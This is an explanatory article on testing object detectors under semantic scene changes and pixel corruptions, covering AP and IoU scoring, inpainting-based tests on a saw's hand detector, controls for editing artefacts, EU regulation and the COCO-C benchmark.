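# Robustness testing of object detectors under semantic scene variation

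## How object detectors are scored, and what makes a scene change semantic

An object detector is a model that finds the objects in an image. For each one, it outputs a box marking the object's location, a class name such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers build detectors into vehicles, robots, surveillance cameras and some safety equipment. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes a woodworking saw whose detector triggers a safe state when a hand comes near the blade.

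Robustness testing measures how well a detector performs on images that differ from its training images. One simple test is to damage the pixels, for instance with noise or blur. But added noise doesn't reproduce changes in the scene itself, such as gloves or sawdust on the hands of someone at a saw bench. Testing under semantic variation means making changes of this kind and counting the detector's errors.

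### Three designs

Modern detectors are neural networks with two main parts. A backbone extracts features from the image, and a detection head predicts classes and boxes from those features. Many recent designs add layers between the two, which *IDDR-NGP* (2026) calls the neck.

In a two-stage detector, one network proposes regions and another classifies them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) slid a small network across the backbone's features to score nine reference boxes at each position for whether they contained an object. The second stage then classified about 300 regions per image and refined their boxes. A one-stage detector skips the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), the paper behind the YOLO family, divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, for 98 boxes in a single pass. *End-to-End Object Detection with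 Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) later introduced DETR, a transformer-based detector that decodes each of a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, into either a box and a class or "no object". Detectors of the first two designs often output several boxes for one object and need non-maximum suppression to discard the near-duplicates. DETR doesn't need this step, and neither do the YOLO models released in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

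### From boxes to a score

Scoring starts with the overlap between a predicted box and a true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one sits 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. This is below the common threshold of 0.5, so the prediction does not count as a match, even though it covers half the true box.

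A predicted box matches a labelled object if the class is right and the IoU exceeds the threshold, and each object can match only one box (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020, *TIDE*). Leftover boxes are false positives, and leftover objects are missed detections, or false negatives. Conventions differ slightly when two boxes qualify for the same object. *TIDE* keeps the one with the greater overlap, while *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the one with the higher confidence.

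Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of labelled objects that get a correct box. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system throws boxes away. A higher threshold usually raises precision and can only lower recall or leave it as it was. Average precision (AP) gets round the choice by running through all thresholds in turn. Suppose an image holds four dogs and a detector outputs four boxes:

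| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The detector never draws a box for the fourth dog, so recall stops at 0.75. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. By the usual convention, the precision at each recall level is the highest precision reached at that level or above, which gives 1.00 for the first quarter of the recall axis, 0.75 for the next two quarters and 0 for the last. AP is therefore 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.625. A user who sets the threshold at 0.5 loses the last box and gets boxes for only two of the four dogs.

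Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over classes, and often also over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Many papers call this mean "AP" and usually report it as a percentage.

Very different detectors can have the same AP. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes three hypothetical detectors that all have an AP of exactly 0.5 on the same image. One finds half the objects and makes no false positives. Another finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each, so half its boxes are wrong. The two might be equally annoying in a photo-search tool, but if they were used to detect hands near a saw blade, the first would miss half the hands and the second would miss none. A fall in mAP under snow or sawdust is similarly ambiguous, because the detector may be missing more objects or producing more extra boxes. Bolya and colleagues separate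 these causes by sorting errors into six types (wrong class, poor location, both at once, duplicate, background, missed object), then fixing one type at a time and recomputing AP.

AP also depends only on the order of the scores. If dim light halved every confidence score a detector gives, its AP would not change, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would remove every object that used to score below 1.0. This matters because a deployed detector needs one fixed threshold, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes. Scores can shift this much in practice. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which covers detectors that take a text prompt, the same object could score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. A threshold of 0.5 would keep most of SAM3's boxes but remove nearly all the boxes from two other models.

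One remedy is to tune the threshold on separate validation images, as *RipBench* (2026) does for each of its rip-current detectors. This helps only to the extent that the validation images resemble the ones in use. The saw-bench dataset in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026) includes bare and gloved hands, but its 2,085 validation images show only bare hands, so a threshold tuned on them would suit bare hands. Tuning the threshold also can't fix every miss. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) separately counts objects that get no box or only one scored below 0.1. A semantic test is therefore easiest to interpret when recall at a stated threshold is reported alongside mAP.

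### COCO

Most semantic tests of detectors start from the dataset introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). Its photographs show everyday scenes in which objects appear among other objects, often small or half hidden. The researchers searched for pairs such as "dog + car" because a search for "dog" alone tends to return large, centred dogs. Their paper proposed 91 object types and reported 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images. The released version has 80 classes and 1.5 million objects, according to *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The 2017 edition has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, and researchers usually report scores on the validation images. Some classes have few examples in the validation set, which contains only nine toasters, so missing one visibly changes the AP for that class.

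On those images, the YOLO26 models of Jocher and colleagues score between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP, depending on size. A separate comparison, *YOLO26* (2026), lists RF-DETR-XXL, a large descendant of DETR, at 59.9 mAP.

Lin and colleagues built COCO (Common Objects in Context) partly so that detectors would learn to use context, which here means everything in the image other than the object in question, including the background, other objects and light. They argued that people need context to identify many objects, such as sunglasses or mobile phones. A detector that has learned to use context may fail when the context changes, even if the object does not.

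### Corruption, semantic change, adversarial perturbation

Every test of this kind creates a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given in testing or use. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, which use images altered to test robustness. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones.

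They also cautioned against comparing raw scores. A model that falls from 90% to 76% still scores higher on shifted images than one that falls from 80% to 75%, though it loses 14 points rather than 5. Their measure, effective robustness, is $\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$, where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ tend to reach. A positive value means the model does better on shifted images than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

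Three more terms describe what has changed in an image, which its origin does not specify. A corruption is a pixel-level operation, such as noise, blur or compression, applied to a whole image regardless of what it shows. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes corruptions as altering images "without changing their semantic content". A semantic change is one that a person can describe in terms of the scene, such as snow on the road, a glove on a hand or a bed in a field. An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually tiny, computed to make a particular model fail.

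Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the source of the 15 standard corruptions, express the difference between the first and the last in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its true label $y$, corruption robustness is an average over a set $C$ of corruptions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P(f(c(x))=y)\right],$$

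while adversarial robustness is a minimum over all perturbations $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

The average describes typical conditions, and the minimum describes the worst case for one model. They differ in how the tester chooses the change, so a change can be both semantic and adversarial. *SADA* (2018), for example, renders 3D scenes and searches for viewpoint, lighting and texture settings that make a detector fail. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise allows large alterations to a picture, provided the original object remains in it. A failure rate from such a search shows that bad cases exist, but not how often a camera would record one.

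Work on detecting unfamiliar inputs uses the word "semantic" differently. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) records that in this work a "semantic shift" means objects of new classes, while a "covariate shift" means a change of domain with the same classes. A gloved hand would be a covariate shift by those definitions, but it is a semantic change in the sense used here.

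### Three hard cases

Synthetic fog is the hardest case to classify. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate theirs from random cloud patterns without accounting for distance, so it is a corruption, and a car 100 metres away may look clearer than one at 10 metres. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses the optical model of fog, in which the fraction of light that arrives from a point at distance $d$ is $e^{-\beta d}$, and $\beta$ sets the thickness. With $\beta$ at 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from the near car gets through and 14% from the far one. This fog follows the layout of the scene and comes close to a semantic change, although the paper classes it as a corruption, along with a whole category named "semantics". *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) offers both families of corruption, flat and depth-based, for testing detectors, and it helps to distinguish them when reading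 results on "weather".

A photograph taken at night shows a semantic change because the light in the scene is different, and the shift is natural because nobody has edited the file. The photograph probably also contains a corruption, since low light brings sensor noise. If a detector misses a pedestrian in it, the darkness and the noise are both possible causes, and we can't separate their effects from the photograph alone.

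Motion blur can be a standard corruption or a semantic change, depending on where it appears. As a standard corruption, it represents a fast-moving camera and blurs the whole frame. Blur confined to a hand means that the hand moved, so it counts as semantic because it describes an event in the scene, even though the pixel arithmetic could be identical. Steckhan and colleagues tested blur of this second kind on a hand detector for the saw, using a generative model to repaint the hand. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, precision and recall each fell by only 0.01, whereas a cut-resistant glove lowered recall by 0.27 and heavy sawdust lowered it by 0.39. These figures come from a short demonstration of a tool, so their exact sizes carry little weight, but the wide gap suggests that a semantic change is not necessarily difficult for a detector. A plausible cause of the glove result is that gloves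 hide the creases, knuckles and fingernails that hand detectors rely on, according to *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*.

### What detection adds to the problem

A classifier gives one label per image, and the label is right or wrong. Detection is harder, according to *Fast R-CNN* (2015), because the system must process many candidate locations and place each box accurately. COCO images contain about seven objects on average and as many as 63, so a detector can fail on part of a scene. It may find five objects of seven, draw a loose box around the sixth, miss the last and add one that is not there. Editing a scene can also change the correct answer. An object pasted into a photograph needs its own label, and it may hide so much of an object behind it that the old label is no longer fair.

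Objects in a scene also affect one another's detection. DETR computes relations between all its predictions and uses the whole image as context. YOLO also processes the full image at once, and Redmon and colleagues report that it mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN did. Even the region proposal network in Faster R-CNN uses a patch of image 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the backbone. Adding an object can therefore change the box, class or score of an unedited object elsewhere in the image, and a tester who scores only the edited region will miss the change.

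To vary scenes, some researchers collect photographs and drawings that already differ from the training images, while others record or simulate bad weather. Some edit existing pictures by pasting in objects, replacing backgrounds or generating a new appearance for an object, and a few render entire scenes by computer. Digital corruptions are the baseline.

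## How a semantic test is designed

Designing a semantic test means choosing which factors to vary, how to vary them, how to keep the labels correct, what counts as a failure and how to summarise the results. Steckhan and colleagues demonstrated their tool, SemProbe, on the hand detector for the woodworking saw. The tool is simple enough to follow step by step.

### Choosing the factors

SemProbe takes its factors from the saw's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. These might include bare and gloved hands, boards being fed past the blade, the workshop's lighting and a fixed camera above the table. SemProbe sorts them under four headings (actors, activities, environment and sensors), following ISO 34503, a standard written for automated driving. Each factor has a few discrete levels, such as light or heavy sawdust, and a text template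 for the image generator. A user can write this catalogue by hand or have a language model help draft it from a plain description of the ODD.

A tester can also start from conditions known to trouble cameras and vision software. In *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, Zendel (2023) looked for such "visual hazards" in existing datasets and found that they contained mostly standard situations. The hazards then guided the creation of WildDash, a dataset of challenging road scenes.

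Both kinds of list leave out factors their writers didn't think of, so the test misses any failures those factors cause. Testing one factor at a time also misses most combinations. Four factors with three levels each make 81 combinations, but a tester who changes one factor at a time tries only the ordinary scene and two altered levels of each factor, or nine combinations in all. SemProbe's published results list each factor separately, so they don't show whether a glove in low light is worse for the detector than the two separate results suggest.

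### Producing the change

The main ways to get a changed scene are collecting, pasting, inpainting (filling a masked region of a picture with generated content) and rendering.

| Method | What the tester controls | Where the labels come from | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Which pictures to include | People draw them | Camera, place and style change along with the factor |
| Pasting | The added object, its size and position | The cut-out supplies one; old labels may need correcting | Hard edges, wrong scale or lighting, hidden objects |
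| Inpainting | The region and the text prompt | The original photograph, or a fresh labelling | A distorted object, visible seams, unrequested objects |
| Rendering | Almost everything in the scene | The software supplies them | Rendered images look different from photographs |

Collected pictures are real, but they give the tester little control. If photographs of gloved hands come from a different workshop with a different camera, a fall in AP can't be attributed to the gloves alone. Steckhan and colleagues add that gathering exhaustive data near dangerous machinery is difficult.

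Rendering allows much more control. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes test images that differ in only one respect, such as a pedestrian's position. The images come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that also supplies the labels, and the researchers modified its code to extract a description of each scene. Their network, which classifies pixels instead of drawing boxes, was also trained on CARLA images. A detector trained on photographs would encounter both the pedestrian's new position and the switch to computer graphics in such a test.

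Inpainting keeps most of a real photograph. In SemProbe, the user uploads a frame from the saw's camera and masks the region to change, either with a brush or by typing a word such as "hand". If the user types a word, Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text, finds a box for it, and a segmentation model called SAM2 turns the box into a pixel-precise mask. The user then picks a factor or writes a prompt, and FLUX.2 [klein], an image generator that removes noise in steps, repaints the masked region to match. FLUX.2 [klein] runs on a single consumer graphics card, so the images don't have to leave the workshop. A YOLO detector then processes the result, and SemProbe displays the original and edited frames side by side with the detector's boxes and scores.

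The two frames share the same table, board and camera. If the editing works as intended, only the hand differs, which is rare in pairs of collected photographs.

### Keeping the labels true

An edited image needs correct labels before anyone can score a detector on it. The easiest method is to reuse the boxes from the original image. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, a later study from the same German institute, used SemProbe to edit 3,591 test photographs from a saw. It kept the original boxes on the grounds that the new hand fills the same region.

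The researchers also measured how far the hands had moved, using a hand-tracking model that marked 21 points on each hand it could find in both versions of a photograph. On average, the points shifted by 22% of the diagonal of the hand's box, whereas a shift below 5% conventionally counts as the same pose. They treat 22% as an upper limit on the true movement because the model tracks gloved hands poorly. If a square box slid sideways by 22% of its diagonal, its IoU with the old box would be only 0.52. A perfect prediction for the moved hand, scored against the old box, would barely pass at a threshold of 0.5 and would fail at every stricter threshold used in COCO scoring.

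Software can also label an added object. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes inpainting unusual objects into street photographs, then prompting another model with each object's name to find its pixels. This is quick, but the labelling model can make mistakes too, possibly on the same unusual objects that confuse the model under test.

When the exact correct output is unknown, a tester can use a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related images must correspond. For example, adding a parked car on one side of a street should not remove the bounding box around a pedestrian on the other side.

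### Deciding what counts as a failure

SemProbe compares the predicted boxes with the true ones at a confidence threshold of 0.5. It also reports how much each confidence score has changed, which can reveal a weakness before the detector misses an object. For example, a hand whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.55 still counts as found, but its score is only 0.05 above the threshold.

Testers can score every labelled object in the edited image, as recall does, or count only the objects that the detector found in the original and lost after the edit. The second count isolates the effect of the edit more clearly, but it leaves out objects that the detector had already missed. In a safety device that detects hands, the hands it had already missed matter just as much.

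The demonstration used a YOLOv10 model trained on overhead frames from a saw. Besides sawdust, the glove and motion blur, Steckhan and colleagues tested low light, and they report precision as well as recall:

| Factor | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy sawdust | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Cut-resistant glove | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Low light | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Motion blur on the hand | −0.01 | −0.01 |

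The table leaves out the starting values, which affect how to interpret the falls in recall. A fall of 0.39 would leave a recall of 0.56 if the detector began at 0.95, but 0.41 if it began at 0.80.

The precision column suggests that under heavy sawdust the detector draws more wrong boxes as well as missing more hands. For example, a detector that began with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.95 would find 90 out of 100 hands and draw about 5 wrong boxes. Under heavy sawdust, it would find 51 and draw about 23 wrong boxes. Some of these errors could come from the labels. If the generator moved a hand but not its label, a correct box around the hand would count as a false positive, and the hand would count as missed.

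The paper also doesn't give the number of images, any measure of uncertainty, or results for an edit meant to change nothing. Nor does it specify which region the researchers masked for low light, although low light in a real workshop would darken the whole frame. Without these details, a saw manufacturer couldn't rely on the figures as a safety measurement.

### Summarising the result

A simple average would hide most of the information here. The mean fall in recall across the four factors is 0.22, but the fall is much smaller for motion blur and much larger for sawdust. The mean would also change if the tester added a second kind of blur.

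Results for each factor are more useful, especially with an estimate of how often the factor occurs. If workers wear gloves in half of all frames, gloves reduce overall recall by 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.14. If heavy sawdust appears in one frame in twenty, it reduces overall recall by 0.05 × 0.39, or about 0.02. Gloves would then cause far more missed hands in total, even though heavy sawdust reduces recall more in the frames where it appears.

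Each figure also needs a margin of error, and the paired design makes this easy to calculate. Let $n$ be the number of labelled hands, $b$ the number that the detector finds only before the edit, and $c$ the number that it finds only after. The fall in recall and its approximate standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The missing image count matters because the uncertainty in the 0.20 fall in low light depends on it. With 20 hands, the detector could have lost five and gained one. The 95% interval would then run from −0.02 to 0.42, so there might be no true effect. With 500 hands, of which the detector lost 125 and gained 25, the interval would be 0.16 to 0.24.

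The formula assumes that the hands are independent examples. Fifty consecutive video frames of one worker violate this assumption, as do fifty images in which the generator paints different gloves on the same hand. A careful analysis would group such images by worker or by original photograph.

Training also adds variation, because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different detectors. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* therefore trains each detector three times and compares runs that share a random seed. With only three pairs, even large effects are hard to confirm. One training method raised mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by 8.7 points on real photographs, but the p-value was 0.071, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

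### When the editor damages the object

The main threat to a test with generated images is that the editing tool may distort the object. If the tool paints a glove with six fingers or smears the outline of a hand, the detector may fail because of a flaw that would not appear in a real photograph. The failure would still look like trouble detecting gloved hands.

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, found evidence of such damage in LANCE, a 2023 tool that uses a language model to rewrite an image's caption and then edits the image to match. They used LANCE to change the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs and tested seven image classifiers on the results. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 85.4%, which looks like a strong dependence on background.

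The researchers then masked the background in both the original and the edited photographs, leaving only the object visible. If LANCE had changed only the backgrounds, the seven classifiers should have scored about the same on both sets. Instead, they averaged 84.4% on the originals and 71.6% on the edited images, and each lost between 11 and 15 points, so LANCE had also altered the objects.

This gap of 12.8 points is about as large as the original fall of 12.3, but object damage may not have caused all of that fall, because a classifier that sees only the object will suffer more from damage to it. Malik and colleagues were also presenting a rival editor that keeps the object fixed and repaints only its surroundings. Even so, the result is clear, and anyone who tests a detector on edited backgrounds could repeat this simple check.

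#### Null edits

A null edit runs the whole editing process but asks for no meaningful change, for instance by repainting a bare hand as a bare hand. If recall still drops, the editing tool caused the drop. Subtracting this drop from the drop measured with a gloved hand gives a better estimate of the glove's effect, provided the tool does about the same damage in both cases.

Malik and colleagues tested DETR with something close to a null edit, regenerating each background from a caption of the original image. The detector's box AP fell from 0.65 to 0.53. With brightly coloured or textured backgrounds, it fell to 0.52. Without the caption version for comparison, a reader might attribute the entire 13-point loss to the strange colours, although backgrounds matching the original description already lowered AP by 12 points.

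Recall distinguishes the conditions better than AP does, possibly because the generator followed the caption and painted extra objects that had no labels. Detecting these objects would lower DETR's AP but not its recall. Recall fell from 0.81 to 0.76 with the caption backgrounds, 0.73 with colours and 0.71 with textures.

SemProbe's motion-blur result may offer some similar reassurance, since it suggests that repainting a hand does not always ruin it. But it is a weak control, because adding a glove or a layer of sawdust probably requires heavier repainting than adding a slight blur.

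A semantic test also needs a control for edges, since a detector might react to the border of an edit rather than its content. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes adding plain white and grey ovals to street photographs before testing detectors that accept text prompts. The ovals contain nothing to recognise, so if a detector reports an object at one, the oval's sharp edge is probably the cause.

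#### Human checks and automatic filters

People can judge whether an edited object still looks like the object named in its label. Ideally, they would name the object and draw its box without knowing which images are edited or how the detector performed. SemProbe's display makes this harder because it shows the user the new picture and the detector's boxes together. Someone who knows that the detector missed a hand may be more likely to call the hand unrealistic, or less likely if they are looking for failures. Tests that alter an object's appearance within limits also require human judgement, because the limits depend on what people still recognise.

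Automatic filters can check thousands of images, but each one measures something narrow. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* reports several such measurements for its edited hands. Structural similarity, on a standard index where 1 means identical pictures, averaged 0.93 over whole images and 0.50 within the hand boxes, so the changes were mostly inside the boxes, as intended. Edges along the box borders were 9% stronger on average after editing, which suggests only mild seams. But the generator worked within a hand-shaped mask, so a measurement along the border of a rectangular box can miss a seam that follows the fingers.

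The hand-tracking model was an unreliable filter for the edited images. It detected at least one hand in 41% of the real test photographs and 31% of the edited ones, so keeping only images with a detected hand would discard most of the real photographs too. Among the hands it detected, 99.7% of the generated ones and 94.7% of the real ones passed a basic anatomy check, so the check did not help identify generated hands.

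Filtering can also make a test too easy. If the filter does badly on the same images as the detector, it will remove the hardest cases and make the detector look better than it is. Even sensible selection limits what the results apply to. Malik and colleagues hand-picked 1,127 photographs from COCO's validation set in which the objects stood out clearly from their backgrounds, and they favoured large objects because the generator sometimes extended small ones. Their results therefore provide little evidence about small or half-hidden objects.

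#### Comparison with real photographs

The most direct check on edited images is to photograph the real change and see whether the detector's score falls by a similar amount. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* allows this comparison for the saw. A small YOLOv8 detector trained on real photographs scored 86.7 mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on the real test set. It scored 39.4 on the edited version, a fall of 47.3 points, and 74.0 on 1,000 real photographs of gloved hands, a fall of 12.7 points. The edited images therefore overstated the real fall by a factor of about 3.7.

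This comparison isn't quite fair to the edited images. Their prompts included jewellery and tattoos, which don't appear in the real photographs. The gloved photographs are also part of the real test set, so they lower the 86.7 score they are compared with. The true gap between bare and gloved hands is therefore probably larger than 12.7 points.

How much edited images exaggerate the drop also depends on the metric. When mAP is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, the detector's score falls by 41.2 points on edited hands and 30.5 on real gloves, a ratio of only 1.35. On real gloves, the detector often finds the hand but draws a loose box, which this stricter metric penalises heavily. A test with edited images could therefore estimate one kind of error fairly well but another badly.

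The edited hands shared some features with real ones. After training on real and edited images together and then briefly on real images alone, the detector scored 92.1 on real gloves, up from 74.0 with the original training. Longer training may account for part of the gain, since the new schedule allowed up to 245 passes through the data and the original allowed only 75.

### Why regulators matter

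SemProbe saves its inputs, outputs and detections as structured records, which a manufacturer could include in a safety file. Steckhan and colleagues cite two European laws as motivation for this, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by BAuA, the institute where most of the SemProbe team works.

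The European Union has amended the AI Act since their May 2026 paper, which describes the Act as classifying systems like the saw's detector as high-risk. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a different section of the Act's annex, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to machines directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists poor robustness among the risks that such requirements address.

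The same amendment narrows the meaning of "safety component", which partly determines whether a system is high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A detector that stops a saw when a hand approaches the blade clearly has a safety function. One that only helps the operator cut boards faster does not, although it could still qualify as a safety component if its failure endangered someone.

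According to a European Parliament summary, the Machinery Regulation also requires an outside assessment of machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It isn't obvious whether this covers a detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

Harmonised standards should eventually give manufacturers more detailed guidance, and a high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards requested for high-risk AI had appeared by then, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development. Until a robustness standard is available, manufacturers have to choose and justify their own factors, controls and sample sizes.

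## Pixel corruption benchmarks

Pixel corruptions are much easier to test than edited scenes. A program adds noise or blur to an existing photograph without moving the objects, so the original bounding boxes still apply. Testers don't need to photograph new scenes or check generated images for errors such as extra fingers.

### From ImageNet-C to COCO-C

The standard set of corruptions comes from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severity levels.

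| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate or do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, stretching of small regions, enlarging a low-resolution picture, file compression |

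The newer classifiers tested did better on corrupted images, but mainly because they did better on all images. AlexNet, from 2012, misclassified 43.5% of clean images, and the later ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate by about as much as it raised AlexNet's.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) tests object detectors on the 15 corruptions. It adapts the corruption code to images of any size and applies it to three datasets. PASCAL-C uses the fairly simple everyday scenes of PASCAL VOC, COCO-C uses the 5,000 COCO validation images, and Cityscapes-C uses street scenes with many small objects. COCO-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each image, 375,000 in total, and needed no new labels. Anyone can run the same test on a new detector to find the severity at which its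 score starts to fall sharply.

Michaelis and colleagues ask researchers not to train on any of the 15 corruptions. They supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for choosing between models during development. Earlier work found that networks trained on some distortions still did badly on new ones, so a detector trained on the test corruptions could score well without being robust in general.

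### Mean and relative performance

The benchmark has two main scores. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average over all corruptions and severities,

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's AP under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this by the AP on clean images:

$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

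Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, for example, scores 36.3 AP on clean COCO images, and its 75 scores on corrupted images average 18.2. Its rPC is therefore 18.2 / 36.3, or about 50.1%. The paper gives 50.2%, presumably from unrounded scores.

The same detector design kept 60.4% of its performance on PASCAL (80.5 to 48.6) but only 33.4% on Cityscapes (36.4 to 12.2). Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as an explanation. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect within COCO, where pixelation harmed detection of objects under 32 by 32 pixels more than detection of those over 96 by 96. But part of the gap between PASCAL and the other two datasets probably comes from the metric. The PASCAL score uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, so a loosely fitting box can still count as correct, while the COCO and Cityscapes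 scores average over thresholds up to 0.95.

The mPC gives every corruption equal weight. The three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the score even for a camera that produces very little noise, and a detector for an indoor camera loses points for errors on snow and frost. Separate scores for each corruption are therefore more useful than the mean.

### Backbones and heads

Michaelis and colleagues tested several detectors on COCO-C, changing the backbone in some and the detection head in others. The "points lost" column shows clean AP minus mPC.

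| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

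Faster R-CNN with the ResNeXt-101 backbone and Cascade Mask R-CNN have almost the same clean AP, though the first relies on a stronger backbone and the second on a more elaborate head that refines its boxes in stages. On corrupted images, Faster R-CNN scores 2.7 points higher. Michaelis and colleagues suggest this is because a better head can't recover information that the backbone failed to extract.

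Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector of the time, has both improvements and extra training data. It loses almost exactly as many AP points under corruption as the plain Faster R-CNN, even though its rPC is much higher (64.7% versus 50.2%). If corruption lowers every detector's AP by about 18 points, the detector with the highest clean AP will always have the highest rPC. A higher rPC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that corruption does less damage, which is close to what Hendrycks and Dietterich saw in classifiers. For this reason, rPC should always appear alongside clean AP and mPC.

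### Why the size of the pixel change is a poor guide

Corruptions that changed the pixels more showed no sign of doing more harm to detectors on PASCAL-C. Michaelis and colleagues compared the rPC under each corruption with that corruption's root mean square error, a measure of how far the pixel values move on average. The correlation would be strongly negative if larger changes did more harm, but it was +0.45, so detectors tended to do slightly better under the corruptions that changed the pixels more. With only 15 corruptions, a correlation of this size could easily be chance.

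A corruption with a smaller pixel error can be worse for a detector's backbone. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. Adding 50 to every pixel gives a root-mean-square error of 50 (ignoring pixels that hit the maximum), but leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged, and so preserves edges and textures. Impulse noise might instead move 3% of the pixels by 150 each. The error is then only $\sqrt{0.03\times150^2}\approx26$, but false edges appear all over the picture. This is worse for the backbone because its filters respond largely to local differences. Fog is more like the brightness change, since it lowers contrast but leaves most outlines in place.

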